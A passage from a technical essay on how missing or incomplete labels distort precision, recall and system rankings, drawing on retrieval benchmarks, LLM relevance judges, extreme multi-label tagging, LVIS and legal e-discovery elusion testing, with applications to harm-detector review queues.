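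Their remedy is to judge any unjudged documents in each new system's top k and add those judgements to the pool. Because the systems' top results overlapped, this took about a third of the judgements that separate evaluations would have needed. As the pool grows, P@k for the older systems stays the same, but recall, AP and nDCG can change. When these metrics are averaged over many queries, the changes could in principle reorder systems. However, in 500 simulated orders of adding systems to each benchmark, no two systems more than 0.001 apart in nDCG@10 swapped places.

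## What happens to system rankings when known labels are removed

The TREC experiments could remove only labels that people had found with the help of earlier systems. *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval* (Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues, 2024) instead built a nearly complete set of labels and then hid most of them.

The D-MERIT dataset uses queries that describe a group, such as camoufleurs of the First World War. A passage is relevant if it shows that someone or something belongs to the group. The members come from Wikipedia's "list of" pages, and the candidate passages come from articles that link to each member. GPT-4 classified about 250,000 candidates as relevant or not. The final dataset has 1,196 queries and 60,333 relevant passages, in a corpus of about 6.5 million article introductions. The median number of relevant passages per query is 22, and the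 mean is 50.

### How complete the labels are

Rassin and colleagues checked 23 queries by pooling the top 20 passages from twelve retrieval systems and having people read the ones that D-MERIT had not marked relevant. The pool contained 346 relevant passages, including 35 that D-MERIT had missed. For the same queries, their method had found 990, so pooling alone would have missed about two thirds of the known relevant passages.

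D-MERIT already had 311 of the 346 relevant passages in the pool, or 90%. Its label recall is probably about 90%, or lower if the same passages are hard for both methods to find. The 35 new passages add only 3.5% to the 990, but this understates how many are missing, because pooling finds only some of them.

GPT-4's judgements add more uncertainty. A human rater reviewed 1,300 of them and agreed with 84.7%. The rater disagreed with GPT-4 on 141 of the 650 passages it had called relevant and 57 of the 650 it had called irrelevant. The rater could see GPT-4's answers, which may have raised the agreement. By this rater's standard, perhaps a fifth of the 60,333 labels are wrong. GPT-4 also rejected about 2,200 candidates for the 23 queries. If 57 in every 650 of those were relevant, it missed about 190 relevant passages. The "full" labels below are therefore a useful reference, but they contain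 errors and omissions.

### The cost of one label per query

The experiment uses twelve systems. Five match weighted words, four compare numerical representations of meaning, and three combine both approaches. The main measure is recall at 20, averaged over queries. The experiment uses Kendall's τ to compare system orders, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, so each swapped pair lowers τ by about 0.03.

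Many retrieval benchmarks have only one labelled passage per query. Rassin and colleagues imitated them by keeping one relevant passage per query and hiding the rest, which removes 98% of the labels. They then compared the resulting system order with the order under full labels:

| Rule for choosing the one label | τ, recall at 5 | τ, recall at 20 | τ, recall at 100 | Pairs in the wrong order, recall at 20 |
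|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random relevant passage | 0.815 | 0.936 | 0.894 | 3.2% |
| Passage from the most-referenced article | 0.727 | 0.696 | 0.818 | 15.1% |
| Shortest relevant passage | 0.585 | 0.696 | 0.545 | 15.1% |
| Longest relevant passage | 0.462 | 0.545 | 0.697 | 22.8% |
| First relevant passage that a retrieval system finds (mean over the twelve systems) | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.523 | 19.2% |

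The random rule does well because it gives every relevant passage of a query the same propensity. The chance that a randomly chosen relevant passage is in the top 20 is exactly the query's recall at 20, so the observed average is correct in expectation even with 98% of the labels hidden. But picking a relevant passage at random requires either finding all of them first or reading random passages until one is relevant. For MS MARCO, a collection of more than 8 million web passages, Rassin and colleagues estimate that this would mean reading about 16,000 passages per query.

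The last row is closest to practice, where annotators usually start from some system's results. Labelling this way favours systems that resemble the one that supplied the labels. For example, QLD, which matches keywords as BM25 does, ranks ninth of the twelve systems with full labels. When labels are selected using BM25, QLD ranks first among the other eleven. When they are selected using any of several meaning-based systems, QLD ranks last. A team whose harm labels come mostly from an earlier detector's review queue has the same problem.

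### How large a gap survives

Rassin and colleagues grouped pairs of systems by how statistically significant their difference was under full labels. With one label per query, chosen by a retrieval system, they found:

- For pairs with p below 0.01, τ was 0.658, with 17.1% of pairs in the wrong order.
- For pairs with p between 0.01 and 0.05, τ was 0.333, with 33.3% in the wrong order.
- For pairs with p of 0.05 or more, τ was 0, which is no better than tossing a coin.

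The middle figure is unreliable. It ranges from −0.583 to 0.333 depending on k, which suggests that few pairs fall in that group. The last figure is unsurprising, since those pairs have no firmly established order even with full labels.

Rassin and colleagues conclude that one label per query is likely to be enough when one system is very significantly better than another. This seems too optimistic, because one in six such pairs still came out in the wrong order. With 1,196 queries, even a small gap between systems can produce a small p-value. Large gaps can also be reversed. Under full labels, the best system, SPLADE++, has a recall at 20 of 24.1%, compared with 14.0% for QLD, but QLD ranked above it with BM25's labels.

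Adding labels helps, but how many a team needs depends on how much the systems differ. With about 20% of the relevant passages labelled, τ reached roughly 0.8 for pairs of systems that differed with p below 0.01, meaning that about one pair in ten was still in the wrong order. For pairs without a significant difference, τ reached 0.8 only with almost all the labels. This is discouraging for anyone tuning a detector, because successive versions usually differ only slightly.

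The experiment did not test P@k directly. With one label per query, recall at 20 is 20 times P@20, so both rank the systems in the same order. With full labels the rankings can differ, because mean recall gives each relevant passage less weight when its query has many of them, while mean P@20 weights them all equally. The results also come from one unusual dataset, built from Wikipedia lists, so the exact percentages may not hold for harm labels.

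### Language models as substitute judges

A team that cannot afford enough human labels might use a language model to supply the missing ones. *Completing Missing Annotation*, described earlier, did this with human help on disputed cases. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) reports that earlier studies typically found a τ above 0.85 between system rankings based on human labels and those based on model labels, although the models often gave higher grades than humans did. The paper suggests a minimum τ of 0.9 for replacing human labels.

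Whether a model passes that test depends partly on the metric. In *NormasTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) had four experts at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts grade 812 query-document pairs as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. Three language models then graded the same pairs, each using two prompts. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 to 0.73 between experts but only 0.32 to 0.53 between a model and an expert. The models overrated relevance. Of the 360 pairs that the experts unanimously called irrelevant, the models marked 23% to 52% as at least partially relevant, depending on the model and prompt.

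Fernandes and colleagues ranked fifteen search systems under each set of labels and compared the orders with the one from the experts' averaged grades. The table also includes mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document:

| Metric | τ with model labels | τ with one expert's labels |
|---|---|---|
| P@10 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.67–0.90 |
| Recall at 10 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.16–0.92 |
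| nDCG@10 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.54–0.94 |
| MRR | 0.83–0.94 | 0.77–0.92 |

Fernandes and colleagues advise against using model labels for precision or recall. However, P@10 was a hard test of those labels. Across all 46 queries, the best system had 88 relevant documents in its top-ten results and the worst had 63, so a few wrong labels could reorder the fifteen systems. The researchers acknowledge that the small number of queries may explain part of the result.

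A single expert was not reliably better than a model. One expert's labels gave a lower τ than every model's labels did on all four metrics, even though that expert's grades were part of the average. The two lowest τ values for recall, 0.16 and 0.30, came from experts who left 99 and 87 pairs ungraded. Missing about a ninth of the labels may therefore have lowered τ for recall more than the models' lenient grading did.

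Accuracy on individual labels is also a poor predictor of how well a judge will compare systems. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025), which used language models to fill gaps in existing labels, found that closer agreement with human labels did not necessarily bring the system order closer to the human one. In *NormasTCU*, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest grading errors, but the other two models often reproduced the experts' system order better. Errors that favour one system can reverse a comparison even when a larger number of errors affecting all systems equally would do it little harm.

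### When the judge resembles the system

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, looked for errors of that second kind. They made a "perfect" ranking by sorting documents by their human labels, made worse ones by swapping a few documents, and compared these with rankings from language models. Under human labels for the 2019 TREC Deep Learning queries, the perfect ranking had an nDCG@10 of 0.892 and a ranker built on Gemini 1.5 Flash had 0.747. When Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels, the order reversed, and the perfect ranking scored 0.864 while the Flash ranker scored 0.947.

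Balog and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards rankers based on language models. However, some of the reversal might occur with any second judge, because the perfect ranking is based on the original judges' labels, and another person would disagree with some of those labels and lower its score too. Balog and colleagues found no sign that the judge preferred text written by a language model, as the perfect ranking's score did not change significantly when they replaced the passages with Gemini's rewrites.

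More recent studies offer more direct evidence. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used eight ranking models as judges and found that they rated their own rankings highest, followed by those of models from the same family, then those of other models. These higher ratings may reflect better rankings rather than bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses this problem and stresses the need to adjust for quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, controls for quality by comparing the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank the same answer gets from other models. Self-preference remained, with or without a grading rubric. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly weakened the preference, so hiding the names does not remove it.

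A detector and a judge from the same family may share false alarms. If the detector ranks a harmless output highly and the judge labels it harmful, P@k rises even though reviewers would find no harm in it. A judge from another family should reduce this risk, but people still need to check some of the labels it adds for each detector, because an error rate averaged over all detectors could hide differences between them.

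### Do missing labels cancel in a comparison?

Some researchers claim that missing labels cannot affect a comparison at all. In *SnapBench*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems that search a gallery of 9,085 items for matches to a photo and a question. They ran each query with a clean photo and with corrupted versions, such as blurred or cropped ones, and measured the drop in performance. Their main measure, called recall at 1, is in effect P@1, the share of queries whose first result is a labelled positive.

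Annotators judged only about 30 candidates per query, so other matching items in the gallery could be unlabelled. Chen and colleagues argue that a missing positive "depresses both sides of Δ equally and cancels out exactly", where Δ is the difference between the clean and corrupted results. They conclude that missing labels cannot affect any of their paired findings.

This is wrong when only one condition retrieves the unlabelled item. Suppose the top ten results for a clean photo and for a blurred one each contain six true positives, so the true P@10 is 0.60 for both. One of the positives has no label:

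| Which top ten contains the unlabelled positive | Observed P@10, clean | Observed P@10, blurred | Observed drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Clean only | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Blurred only | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Blurring does no damage in any of these cases, but the labels show a loss in one and a gain in another. In general, if the clean top k contains u₁ unlabelled positives and the corrupted top k contains u₂:

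Observed drop = true drop − (u₁ − u₂)/k

The error disappears only when u₁ and u₂ are equal. In *SnapBench*, u₂ may be larger because the annotators' candidates came from searches with the clean photos. A matching item that appears only after corruption is less likely to have a label, so the benchmark may exaggerate how much corruption hurts.

Chen and colleagues' better defence is their estimate that missing positives change the absolute score by at most 0.22 percentage points. If that is right, any measured drop is also off by at most 0.22 points. This error is small compared with the average 5.3-point drop from corrupted photos, but it matters more for corrupted questions, which changed average scores by less than one point. However, the estimate comes from checking only 20 of the about 9,000 unjudged gallery items for each of 100 queries.

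To compare two systems' P@k, people need to read only the unlabelled items that appear on just one of the two top-k lists. An item on both lists contributes equally to both scores, whatever its true label. If two detectors' top 50s share 30 outputs, reading at most 20 from each list gives the exact difference in P@50 for that queue. The team needs labels for the shared 30 only if it also wants to know each detector's P@50.

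## Tagging with thousands of labels

Any of thousands of labels might apply to a document, so a person tagging it has to answer a separate question for each label, rather than the same question about many documents as in a test collection. Wikipedia has about 500,000 categories, and *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification* calculates that a person spending one second on each would need almost six days to check a single article.

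Nobody checks every article against every label, so every article is missing some labels that apply to it. *Extreme Multi-label Loss Functions for Recommendation, Tagging, Ranking* (Jain, Prabhu and Varma, 2016) gives the example of the Wikipedia article on the *Divine Comedy*. Wikipedia's editors gave it 15 labels, including "Epic poems in Italian", but left out "Dante Alighieri" and "Allegory". If a tagger suggests "Dante Alighieri", the suggestion is correct but is scored as an error because the editors didn't record that label.

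### Why P@1, P@3 and P@5

The older measure for tagging is the Hamming loss, which counts the labels on which the prediction and the record disagree. It is almost useless with 500,000 labels. A tagger that gave the *Divine Comedy* no labels at all would disagree with the record on only 15 labels, making it 99.997% correct. Jain and colleagues also point out that a tagger's suggestions usually have to fit into a few slots on a page, so a tagger should be judged on whether its top few are right.

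P@k is the fraction of a model's top k labels that are recorded as correct. By convention, k is 1, 3 or 5, which suits items with only a few recorded labels. Jain and colleagues report P@1, P@3 and P@5 for six datasets with between 4,000 and 8.8 million labels.

A tagger could score well on P@k without ever predicting most of the labels. On AmazonCat-13K, a product dataset, 4.8% of the labels account for 80% of all recorded positives, and even a baseline that gives every product the same most common labels has a P@1 of 29.9%.

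### How incomplete the labels can be

Most of these datasets have no complete labels to compare with, but Abu-El-Haija, Kothari and colleagues (2016) checked a sample of theirs in *YouTube-8M*. The dataset has 8.3 million videos and 4,800 possible labels, such as "Guitar" or "Motorsport". An automatic system assigned an average of 1.8 labels per video, using metadata, comments and similar signals. The researchers drew over 8,000 videos at random and had three people rate the labels of each one exhaustively.

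By the raters' standard, the recorded labels had a precision of 78.8% and a recall of 14.5%, so about a fifth of them were wrong and six in seven of the true labels were missing. If the sample is typical, a video has about ten true labels on average (1.8 × 0.788 / 0.145), of which about 1.4 are recorded.

Abu-El-Haija and colleagues scored their three best systems on both kinds of label. Their "Hit@1" is the same as P@1, and their other measure is R-precision, which sets k to the number of labels the video has:

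| System | P@1, recorded labels | P@1, human labels | R-precision, recorded labels | R-precision, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Bag of Frames | 62.7% | 68.6% | 55.1% | 29.0% |
| LSTM | 64.5% | 69.1% | 57.3% | 30.5% |
| Mixture of experts | 63.3% | 70.1% | 55.8% | 29.1% |

P@1 changed surprisingly little. If every true label had the same 14.5% chance of being recorded, a system with a true P@1 of 70% would score only about 10% on the recorded labels. The observed scores were instead about nine tenths of the scores on human labels. Wrong recorded labels may have raised the observed scores a little, and the two sets of videos differ, but the main reason is probably that the systems learned from recorded labels, so their first guess tends to be a label that the automatic system would also record. A tagger trained on other data, or a language model working from written definitions,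 would not have this advantage, and its P@1 could drop much more.

R-precision fell by almost half because k rose from about two labels per video to about ten, and the systems' lower-ranked guesses are worse.

Abu-El-Haija and colleagues conclude that the recorded labels are reliable enough for comparing approaches. The R-precision order supports this conclusion, but under P@1 the LSTM and the mixture of experts swap places. That swap could be due to chance, since the human-rated gap is one percentage point, with a standard error of up to about 0.7. All three systems also learned from the same labels, which makes this an easy test.

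### Dividing each hit by its propensity

Jain and colleagues try to correct P@k instead of collecting more labels. If annotators record a certain label in only one in ten of the cases where it applies, each recorded case represents about ten true ones, so a correct suggestion of that label should count as ten.

For one item, let yⱼ be 1 if the label at rank j is true and 0 otherwise. Let rⱼ be 1 if annotators recorded it, and let eⱼ be its propensity. Then:

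Propensity-scored P@k = (1/k) × Σ rⱼ / eⱼ, summed over ranks 1 to k

The proof that this is right on average takes three steps:

1. If the label is true, rⱼ is 1 with probability eⱼ and 0 otherwise. The expected value of rⱼ/eⱼ is eⱼ × (1/eⱼ) + (1 − eⱼ) × 0 = 1.
2. If the label is false, annotators never record it, so rⱼ/eⱼ is always 0.
3. In both cases the expected value of rⱼ/eⱼ equals yⱼ. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected score is (1/k) × Σ yⱼ, which is the true P@k.

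Step 3 holds even if labels tend to go missing together, but the proof requires that every propensity is known and above zero, that the recorded labels used for scoring did not influence the ranking, and that no recorded label is false. YouTube-8M would badly violate the last condition. A false label with a propensity of 0.1 also counts as ten correct suggestions.

Correcting recall in this way would also require the item's total number of true labels.

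### Estimating propensity from label frequency

The estimator in the section on test collections also divided by a probability, but there the evaluators had set the probability themselves by choosing what to sample. Here someone has to estimate it. Jain and colleagues propose a formula based on how often a label occurs in the dataset:

e = 1 / (1 + C × exp(−A × log(n + B))), where C = (log N − 1) × (B + 1)ᴬ

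N is the number of items, n is the number of items with this label on record, and A and B are constants fitted to the data. The logarithms are natural. The formula is easier to read when rearranged:

e = 1 / (1 + (log N − 1) × ((B + 1)/(n + B))ᴬ)

A label recorded once has a propensity of 1/log N, whatever A and B are, and the propensity approaches 1 as the label becomes common. For 1.8 million Wikipedia articles, with Jain and colleagues' constants A = 0.5 and B = 0.4, the values are:

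| Times the label was recorded | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Value of one correct suggestion | 14.4 | 5.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

To fit the constants A and B, Jain and colleagues needed cases where they could tell a label was missing. For Wikipedia they used the category tree. An article in a category should also belong to every category above it, so they counted any of those that was absent as a missing label. They then plotted the share of labels present against label frequency and fitted the curve. For Amazon products, where the labels are related products, they used the shop's "also viewed" and "also bought" lists and got A = 0.6 and B = 2.6. For other datasets they suggest the averages, A = 0.55 and B = 1.5, which many later papers have used.

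### Scores above 1

Suppose a tagger suggests three labels with propensities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and annotators recorded the first and third. Plain P@3 is 2/3, or 0.67. The corrected score is:

(1/0.9 + 0 + 1/0.1) / 3 = (1.11 + 10) / 3 = 3.70

A single estimate of precision can exceed 1, even though true precision cannot. For example, if all three labels are true, the true P@3 is 1. Annotators record the third label only one time in ten. The corrected score averages 4.00 when they record it and 0.67 when they don't. The overall mean is 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 4.00 = 1.00, consistent with the proof.

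The price of being right on average is a large variance. For a true label, rⱼ/eⱼ equals 1/eⱼ with probability eⱼ, so the mean of its square is eⱼ × (1/eⱼ²) = 1/eⱼ. Subtracting the square of its mean, which is 1, gives:

Variance of rⱼ/eⱼ = (1 − eⱼ) / eⱼ

This is 0.11 for a propensity of 0.9, 1 for 0.5, 9 for 0.1 and 99 for 0.01. If the three labels go missing independently, the score in the example has a standard deviation of 1.06. The average score over 10,000 similar items has a standard error of about 0.01, but over 100 items it is 0.11, which is too large to separate most pairs of systems. Jain and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error. The bound grows in proportion to the largest weight in the data, so lowering the smallest propensity from 0.1 to 0.01 makes it ten times looser.

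### What normalisation does

Because scores can exceed 1, Jain and colleagues suggest dividing a system's total by the highest total any set of suggestions could earn on the same recorded labels. Suppose the item in the example has another recorded label, with a propensity of 0.2, which the tagger missed. The best three suggestions would then have scored (10 + 5 + 1.11)/3 = 5.37, so the normalised score is 3.70/5.37 = 0.69.

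The divisor is the same for every system, so normalisation never changes their order. But the result no longer estimates P@k. If no item has more than k recorded labels, the divisor adds up the weights of every recorded label, and with correct propensities its expected value is 1/k times the total number of true labels. The ratio then approximates recall at k, pooled over all items. This is useful, but readers will not expect it in a column labelled "propensity-scored precision".

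Readers may not be able to tell which version they are looking at. *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities* points out that *The Extreme Classification Repository* (Bhatia, Dahiya and colleagues, 2016), which hosts the field's shared datasets and results, gives the formula for the unbiased version but lists normalised values.

On Amazon-670K, which has 670,000 labels, Jain and colleagues' tagging algorithm has a plain P@1 of 38.9%, a normalised score of 29.9% and an unnormalised score of 326%. An average over a whole test set should be close to the true value, which can't exceed 100%, so chance can't explain 326%. If annotators recorded no false labels, the true propensities of the top-ranked labels must on average be at least 3.3 times the assumed ones.

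### The case against the propensity formula

Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues report that 326% figure in *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification*. They accept the proof but dispute almost everything it relies on.

They first question the fit. When they repeated the Wikipedia procedure, only about 40,000 of the 500,000 labels had enough subcategories to be used. About 300,000 had none, so the procedure could never count them as missing. Labels can also go missing in ways that a category tree does not reveal. Among the usable labels, individual propensities varied widely around the curve. They also could not find out where the extra product data for Amazon had come from.

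The formula also gives a different propensity for the same annotators if the dataset grows. For example, it gives 0.39 for a label recorded 100 times in 1.8 million articles. If someone copies the whole dataset 100 times, it gives 0.82, even though the label's share of articles is the same and the annotators are no more careful. Constants fitted on one dataset therefore have no clear meaning on another, which undermines the practice of reusing the averages.

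Another objection is that the formula gives each label the same propensity for all items. Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues doubt that editors would forget the label "Italy" on an article with "Italy" in its title, but editors might forget it on other relevant articles. Suppose the true propensities are 0.9 for the obvious articles and 0.3 for the others, and the formula assigns 0.6 to both. A tagger that finds the obvious articles then scores 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 per correct suggestion on average, while one that finds the others scores 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The correction leaves the threefold advantage of the obvious articles unchanged. The same would happen with harm labels if annotators mostly record the blatant cases.

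Labels may also depend on each other. An editor who remembers that Italy belongs to the European Union may be more likely to remember the United Nations too. Step 3 of the proof shows that this dependence does no harm to P@k, although it can matter for measures that are not simple sums.

To see what wrong propensities do in practice, the researchers took standard datasets, treated their labels as complete, and removed some according to a known rule. One rule was Jain and colleagues' formula and the other was a power law, a different curve that also depends on label frequency. They trained taggers with each set of propensities and scored them with each. These are the P@1 results for a reduced version of AmazonCat:

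| Rule used to remove labels | Propensities used in training | True P@1 | Corrected with the formula | Corrected with the power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Formula | 86.3% | 86.6% | 182.7% |
| Formula | Power law | 78.9% | 79.4% | 389.4% |
| Power law | Formula | 67.3% | 44.9% | 64.0% |
| Power law | Power law | 82.8% | 44.3% | 82.2% |

The corrected score is close to the true score in all four rows when the propensities are right, but it ranks the worse tagger higher under both rules when they are wrong. The last two rows show no obvious sign of this error, because 44.9% and 44.3% are plausible scores.

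### Missing labels and rare labels

The formula gives rare labels low propensities, so a correct rare label earns a high score. Many researchers have therefore used propensity-scored precision to show that their systems handle rare labels well. Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues argue that this confuses propensity, which concerns how often annotators overlook a label, with rarity, which concerns how often the label applies. Annotators can reliably notice a rare harm category yet often overlook a common one.

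When the score is used to correct for missing labels, it is meant to estimate the P@k that complete labels would give, so it makes no sense to speak of a trade-off between it and ordinary P@k. Rewarding rare labels is a different goal, and nothing justifies these particular weights for it. A team that cares more about some categories could choose its own weights, for example by severity.

Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues suggest other measures for rare labels. The macro-averaged F-measure combines precision and recall for each label. Coverage is the share of labels the system gets right at least once. Both are easier to interpret, but missing labels still distort them. *Addressing the long tail problem in XMLC* (2025) lists the group's later work on measures of long-tail performance.

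Two results support the original method. Jain and colleagues report that their algorithm increased click-through rates on search advertisements in Bing, so optimising these scores can produce suggestions that people want. But favouring rare advertisements might increase click-through rates even if the propensities were wrong. The critics' own experiment on Yahoo R3, a set of user ratings for 1,000 items, gives more direct support, because training with the default formula raised true P@1 from 60.8% to 66.0%.

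In the same experiment, the training labels came from items that users had chosen to rate, but some users had also rated ten items picked at random. Comparing the two sets gives each item's propensity directly. Training with these measured propensities raised P@1 to 73.7%, compared with 68.1% for a method that learns propensities from the training labels alone. That method needs extra assumptions, because a rarely recorded label may be either rarely true or often overlooked.

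Fitting the formula's constants to the Yahoo data made the results worse, with a P@1 of 48.6%, because the formula can't produce low enough propensities. Users liked about 88 of the 1,000 items on average, and the training labels include about four of those, so the typical propensity is about 0.045. The formula gives any label recorded at least once a propensity of at least 1/log N, which is 0.11 when N is about 12,000 training users.

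Random checks of this kind work better for short lists of labels than for long ones. Ten random Yahoo items include, on average, about 0.9 that the user likes. If an article has 20 true labels out of 500,000, ten random labels include an average of 0.0004 true ones, so annotators would have to check about 25,000 labels to find a true one.

The critics also make a simpler suggestion for labels arranged in a tree. If the tree shows that a parent label is missing, a script can add it, so there is no need to estimate how often such labels are missing.

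### Recording what people checked

Another solution is to leave most labels unchecked, record which ones were checked, and score only those. *LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) describes an image dataset designed this way, with over 1,000 object categories and a planned 164,000 images. Checking every category in every image would have taken more than 164 million judgements.

Each category instead has two sets of images:

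- **The positive set** contains images in which annotators found the category and tried to mark every instance of it.
- **The negative set** contains images in which annotators looked for the category and did not find it.

If a system reports a canoe in an image that belongs to neither set for "canoe", the report does not count for or against it. The system isn't told which categories will be scored on which images, so it has to try all of them.

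To build the positive sets, annotators went through each image repeatedly, each time naming an object from a category nobody had yet marked, until three people had found nothing to add. The team ran this process twice and kept only the categories that came up both times. Up to five other annotators then judged whether every instance of each category had been marked. In 9% of cases they judged that some were missing, and the scoring ignores false alarms for that category in those images.

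To build each category's negative set, the team drew images at random from outside the positive set and asked up to five people whether the category appeared. The team rejected an image if anyone said yes. Each negative set holds 1% of all images, and each positive set holds at most 1%. Scoring therefore needs at most about 3.3 million image-category pairs, a fiftieth of the total.

Gupta and colleagues tested the design with three existing systems on 80 categories for which another dataset, COCO, has dense labels. Average precision was 34.1%, 36.0% and 41.2% with the COCO labels and 34.4%, 36.0% and 41.7% with the LVIS labels. Both sets of labels gave the same ranking and nearly the same scores, but this is not a hard test because the three systems' scores are so far apart.

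This resembles deleting unjudged documents, which is risky (see the section on test collections). But the negatives here are a random sample, whereas those in a pool are documents that earlier systems ranked highly, so a new kind of system is tested against the same negatives as an old one. It still gets no credit for finding objects that every annotator overlooked.

Precision on such data is not a direct estimate of precision in a real queue, because positives are far more common in the scored images than in ordinary ones. Suppose a category appears in 100 of the 164,000 images, all in its positive set, and its negative set has 1,640 images. A system flags 80 of the positive images and 4 of the negative ones, so its precision on the scored images is 80/84, or 0.95. But the negative set is a 1% sample, so 4 false alarms there correspond to about 400 in the whole collection, and the real precision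 is about 80/480, or 0.17. A team can make this correction without modeling how people forget labels, because it knows what fraction of the negatives it sampled.

For harm labels, the equivalent is to store three values for each output and category: present, checked and absent, or not checked.

### Reading the suggested tags

When only the quality of the top few tags matters, people can check those tags directly. Zhang, Uçar and colleagues (2024) did this in *From Lazy to Prolific* for systems that suggest search phrases for eBay listings. The recorded labels are the searches that led buyers to click on a listing, so unpopular listings have very few labels, and 89% of all listings have fewer than five.

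On these labels, the researchers' system, PUSL, had a P@3 of 34.5% for listings with few labels and 56.1% for those with many. The researchers then had it produce five phrases per listing. People judged the phrases for 100 listings from each of three groups and found between 93.7% and 98.0% of them relevant. The two results are not strictly comparable because the groups and values of k differ, but a gap this wide must come mostly from missing labels.

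The human check also compared PUSL with One2One, an older method that always fills its quota:

| Listings | Share of all listings | PUSL phrases judged relevant | One2One phrases judged relevant | Distinct phrases from PUSL when asked for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many clicks, many labels | 11% | 98.0% | 93.8% | 3.3 |
| Many clicks, few labels | 15% | 93.7% | 80.0% | 3.1 |
| Few clicks, few labels | 73% | 96.1% | 96.0% | 3.0 |

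PUSL looks better or equal in every row, but it repeats phrases and offers only about three different ones. If the percentages refer to distinct phrases, PUSL provides about three relevant phrases for five slots, while One2One provides between four and five. One2One would then have a higher P@5 in all three groups if the denominator were fixed at five.

Zhang and colleagues also make this point about denominators. A third system, GROOV, usually produces a single phrase. On listings with few labels, its precision is 54.8% if the denominator is the number of phrases it produced, and 9.4% if the denominator is the six phrases requested. Zhang and colleagues call the second measure "budget accuracy", which is the same as P@k.

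The question judges are asked also matters. They considered every phrase from GPT-4 relevant, but only 16% of those phrases were searches that buyers actually use, compared with 72% of PUSL's. A reviewer asked whether a harm category "could apply" to an output may be just as generous.

Zhang and colleagues had one person try to list every suitable phrase for a listing. For popular listings with many labels, the person produced 6.7 distinct phrases on average, while buyers' searches had supplied 83. People tended to repeat themselves after about ten. Asking an annotator to think of every label is therefore a poor way to complete a record, and judging five suggested tags is much easier.

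## Legal document review and what lies below the cut-off

In a large lawsuit, each side has to find the relevant documents among far more documents than its lawyers can read. The lawyers usually have no existing labels to score a search against. They know how many of the documents they read were relevant, but they can learn what they missed only by reading some of the rest.

### Lawyers who thought they had found three quarters

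Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested IBM's search system STAIRS on just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) from the defence of a corporate lawsuit. The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals searched for each one, and the lawyer who made the request graded the results. The search continued until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

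Blair and Maron measured precision and recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Mean precision was 79%, but mean recall was only 20%.

The lawyers could not have detected this from their searches' high precision. One request had a precision of 99.0% and a recall of 78.7%, while another had a precision of 100% and a recall of 2.8%. Many of the missed documents used unexpected words. A search for reports of an accident used the word "accident", but people who were involved, and perhaps to blame, had written about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". A harm detector could similarly miss harmful outputs with veiled wording, and reviewers who read only its top 50 would not see them.

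To estimate recall, Blair and Maron had to find relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of all documents were relevant, so a random sample of manageable size would have contained very few. They instead sampled from sets in which they expected a higher proportion of missed relevant documents. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) explains how they built these sets. If a successful search had required four terms, they looked at documents that matched some but not all of the terms, which gives 14 separate sets. The lawyers graded the samples without knowing that these were not ordinary search results.

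The count excluded relevant documents outside these sets, so apart from sampling error, the 20% is an upper limit on recall. Blair and Maron thought they might have found fewer than half of the missed documents. If they found exactly half, the true recall was about 11%.

Blair also points out that evaluators have an awkward incentive, because the less effort they put into looking for missed documents, the higher the recall they measure. He reports that IBM claimed a recall of 80–90% from internal studies.

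### The elusion test

A random sample of all the unread items estimates the share of them that are positive, which is the residual risk described in the first section. The estimate doesn't depend on anyone's idea of where to look. Lawyers call this share elusion, and *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes it as precision in the unreviewed documents.

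Take the earlier example, in which a team reads the top 50 of 10,000 outputs and finds 40 harmful ones. The team then draws 500 of the other 9,950 outputs at random, reads them and finds 3 harmful ones:

Elusion = 3/500 = 0.6%

Estimated number missed = 9,950 × 0.006 ≈ 60

Estimated recall = 40 / (40 + 60) = 0.40

Elusion is hard to interpret without the number of positives found. The team's elusion was 0.6%, but it would have been only 1.0% if they had read nothing.

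The exact 95% interval for 3 positives in 500 is 0.12% to 1.74%. That means 12 to 174 missed outputs, so recall could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.76.

The interval is this wide because its precision depends mainly on the number of positives in the sample. The relative standard error of a small count is about 1 divided by the square root of the count, or 58% for a count of 3. When positives are rare, even a large sample contains few of them. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 12, and the interval for recall would still run from 0.28 to 0.56.

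The interval for recall is narrower when a team has already found most of the positives. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example in which reviewers find 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. The number missed is between 60 and 810, which is about as uncertain as in the 10,000-output queue. But recall is between 83% and 99%, because the review had already found about 4,000 relevant documents (a total implied by these figures). A team that can read only 50 outputs will rarely have found most of the positives.

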